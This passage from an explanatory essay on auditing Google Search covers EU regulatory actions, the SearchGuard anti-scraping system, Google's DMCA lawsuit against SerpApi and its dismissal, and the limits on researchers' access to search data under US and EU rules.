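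In March 2024 the Commission used the Act to ask the companies behind Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and other services how they were dealing with risks from generative AI, including false answers. Such a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

The European Commission's main recent ruling on Google's rankings came under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which concerns competition. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July, the Commission found that Google Search ranked Google's own services, such as those for flights and shopping, more favourably than those of other companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of turnover, and that the decision did not cover AI Overviews. The finding supports Noble's more general claim that commercial interests can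 affect what Google puts first, but not her claim that buying advertisements raises a site's organic rank.

### Who can check the results?

Regulators and reformers need to know what Google shows people, and outsiders can learn this only by collecting results. Urman and Makhortykh used a script to collect about 3,400 pages a day, because doing this by hand would have taken 56 hours of work every day at one minute a page. Google's terms forbid automated collection, and the company offers no public service that supplies such results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results*.

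Google also blocks automated searches with a system called SearchGuard. Masnick (2026) explains in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that SearchGuard sends a small program to any visitor it doesn't recognise. An ordinary browser runs the program and returns the information Google wants without the user noticing, but software that sends huge numbers of searches usually can't. Xu and colleagues still managed to run more than 55,000 searches in the spring of 2026.

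SerpApi, a company that sells copies of Google's results, found a way around SearchGuard. Google sued it in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a law that forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted work. On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, for two reasons:

- Many results pages contain nothing that Google says is under copyright, so the law doesn't cover them. Google may not bring this part of its claim again.
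- Some pages include licensed material, such as photographs in the boxes of facts known as Knowledge Panels. Google had not shown that the owners had authorised it to protect their work with SearchGuard. The judge allowed Google to try again on this point.

Google filed a new complaint on 10 August, and SerpApi asked the judge to dismiss that one too, as PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* reports. The law remains unsettled. In a similar case, the discussion site Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity, and another court let most of the copyright-lock claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

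SerpApi (2026) says researchers are among those who rely on access to search results. The company has a business to defend, but the point is fair. If Google had won on ordinary results pages, an academic who got past SearchGuard to test for racism could have faced the same kind of lawsuit. The dismissal removes much of that risk for pages without copyrighted material, but Google can still block auditors or accuse them of breaking its terms.

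Even a perfect outside audit would record only what Google showed. To find out why, researchers would need Google's own records, such as what people clicked after each query. The American remedies give some of these records to companies that plan to compete with Google, but not to scholars. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers apply through a national regulator for a company's internal data, as long as they are studying systemic risks in the EU. A researcher studying what people in Illinois click on after searching "black girls" would probably not qualify under either system.
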